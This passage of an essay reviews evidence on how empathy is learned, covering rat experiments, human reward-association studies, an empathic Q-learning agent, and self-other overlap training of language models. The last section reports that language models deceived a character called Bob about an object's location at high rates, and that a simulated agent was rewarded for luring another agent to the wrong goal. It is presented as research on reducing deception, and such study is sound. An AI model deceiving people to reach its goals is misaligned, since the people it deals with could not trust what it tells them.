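*Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* reports that rats pressed a lever less often when a sound warned of a shock to another rat, and much less often still when it warned of a shock to themselves. They could evidently tell the two apart, as Byrnes's argument requires, but the threat to the other rat still affected their behavior. Either a partly corrected reward model or an evolved concern for others would produce this result.

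The behaviour also varies with the test. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues found no difference between the sexes. The review *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes a later version by Hess and colleagues, in which rats had to choose between food that came with a shock to the neighbour and no food at all. In this version, females delivered more shocks than males.

### People whose pay depended on somebody else's feelings

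A person can also learn to value another's happiness because it actually predicts a reward. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025) tested this in four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. As Wachtel describes in *How the Brain Learns to Care*, participants watched a cartoon character enjoy or suffer everyday events, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle, and gained or lost money after each scene. The character's happiness predicted a gain for some participants and a loss for others.

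Participants who had gained from the character's happiness later reported more empathy for it in new scenes that carried no reward. They also worked harder for rewards while they watched its happy moments. In the last experiment, they chose gift cards for the character and were more likely to pick one it would like, or hesitated longer before picking another, even when the kinder choice meant giving up points.

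In the two-feature model, this means giving the case (1, 0) a real reward. The learned value then extends correctly from one scene to the next, without confusion between self and other. The experiments are good evidence that people can attach value to someone's state of mind and apply it in new situations. They don't distinguish Millidge's account from Byrnes's, because both allow for a reward model that learns from real rewards.

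The new experiments support a third possibility, which a commenter put to Byrnes. Children depend on other people, so other people's happiness often predicts their own, and they might learn to value it and keep doing so as adults. Byrnes replied that people drop most childhood habits when the situation changes. For example, he was not allowed to drive as a child, but started without hesitation when he was old enough. The experiments show that the learned value outlasts the payments, but only within an online study. To answer Byrnes, they would have to show that it lasts for years after other people's happiness has stopped predicting one's own.

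### Empathy written into a program

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an agent that uses its own value function to judge another's situation. The agent learns *Q*(*s*, *a*), the value of taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, the program also constructs a state in which the agent and its neighbour have changed places. A second network then learns to predict

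*β*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a*)] + (1 − *β*)*γ* max *Q*(*s′*_swapped, *a*),

where *β* is the agent's selfishness and each maximum is over the possible actions. At *β* = 1 the agent considers only itself.

Suppose one move is worth 10 to a robot, after discounting, but leaves a cat in a position the robot would value at 2 for itself. Another move is worth 8 to each, also after discounting. A selfish robot chooses the first move. With *β* = 0.5, the moves score 6 and 8, so the robot chooses the second.

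In a small grid world, a robot and a cat could harm each other. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less but took longer to learn to survive. In a second world, a robot and a simulated person collected batteries, and each battery was worth less to its collector than the one before. A robot with *β* = 0.5 shared the batteries most evenly.

The designers programmed the swap, so these results don't show that empathy arises by itself. The agent with *β* = 1 is more relevant, because it also had a learned value function and it harmed the cat most. Injuring the cat removed the only danger in its world, so the agent gained reward by distinguishing its own injuries from the cat's. This fits Byrnes's view. But the agent had no world model trained on its senses, and its input marked the robot as 1 and the cat as −1, so Millidge's argument gives little reason to expect empathy in this agent.

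The swap assumes that the other agent likes what the robot likes, a limit that would apply to natural empathy too. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, while a cat would not.

### Making self and other more alike in a language model

Millidge suggested that designers might edit an AI system's latent states so that its reward model also applies to people. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried something similar to reduce deception. They gave a language model pairs of prompts that were identical except that one concerned the model and the other concerned a burglar called Bob, such as recommending a room to itself or to Bob. They then trained the model to reduce the mean squared difference between its internal activations on the two prompts in each pair.

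In the test, the model's goal is to steal a valuable object, and Bob asks which room the object is in. Sending him to the wrong room counts as deception. The last two columns give results on two different stories, in which all three models had deceived Bob at least 98% of the time before training.

| Model | Deceptive before | When asked to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
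|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 73% | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9% | 0% | 7% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 3% | 0% | under 1% |

The models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. When Bob and the model had seen an object in different places, two of the models correctly identified where Bob thought it was every time, and the third did so 95% of the time. General ability fell slightly in the two larger models.

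This striking change in behaviour doesn't show that the models came to value Bob's success. A model that recommends a room to itself will name the one with the valuable object, and training it to process the two requests alike could teach it to name that room to Bob too. The experiment also can't distinguish between the two accounts, because the overlap came from deliberate training and nobody measured a predicted reward.

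Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simulated agent that knew which of two landmarks was the goal and earned a reward for luring a second agent to the other one. They made its activations when the second agent was in view resemble its activations when the second agent was out of view. The agent then behaved almost honestly, although deception still earned a reward. The simplest explanation is that it learned to act as though it were alone, in which case it would go straight to the goal.

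In this second test, an added loss maintained the overlap while the reward pushed against it. The added loss therefore resembles the extra mechanism that both Millidge and Byrnes think lasting empathy needs. One could remove it, continue training on reward, and see whether the deception returns.

A more direct test would measure the reward model itself. Millidge suggests presenting an agent with test situations during training to find out what it empathises with. One could place a Dreamer agent among similar agents and record the reward it predicts whenever another agent receives one. If Byrnes is right, this predicted reward should rise briefly early in training, then fall to almost zero for events the agent often sees. If it stayed high after thousands of such events, and the agent had no added mechanism to preserve it, Millidge's original argument would be stronger than he now claims.
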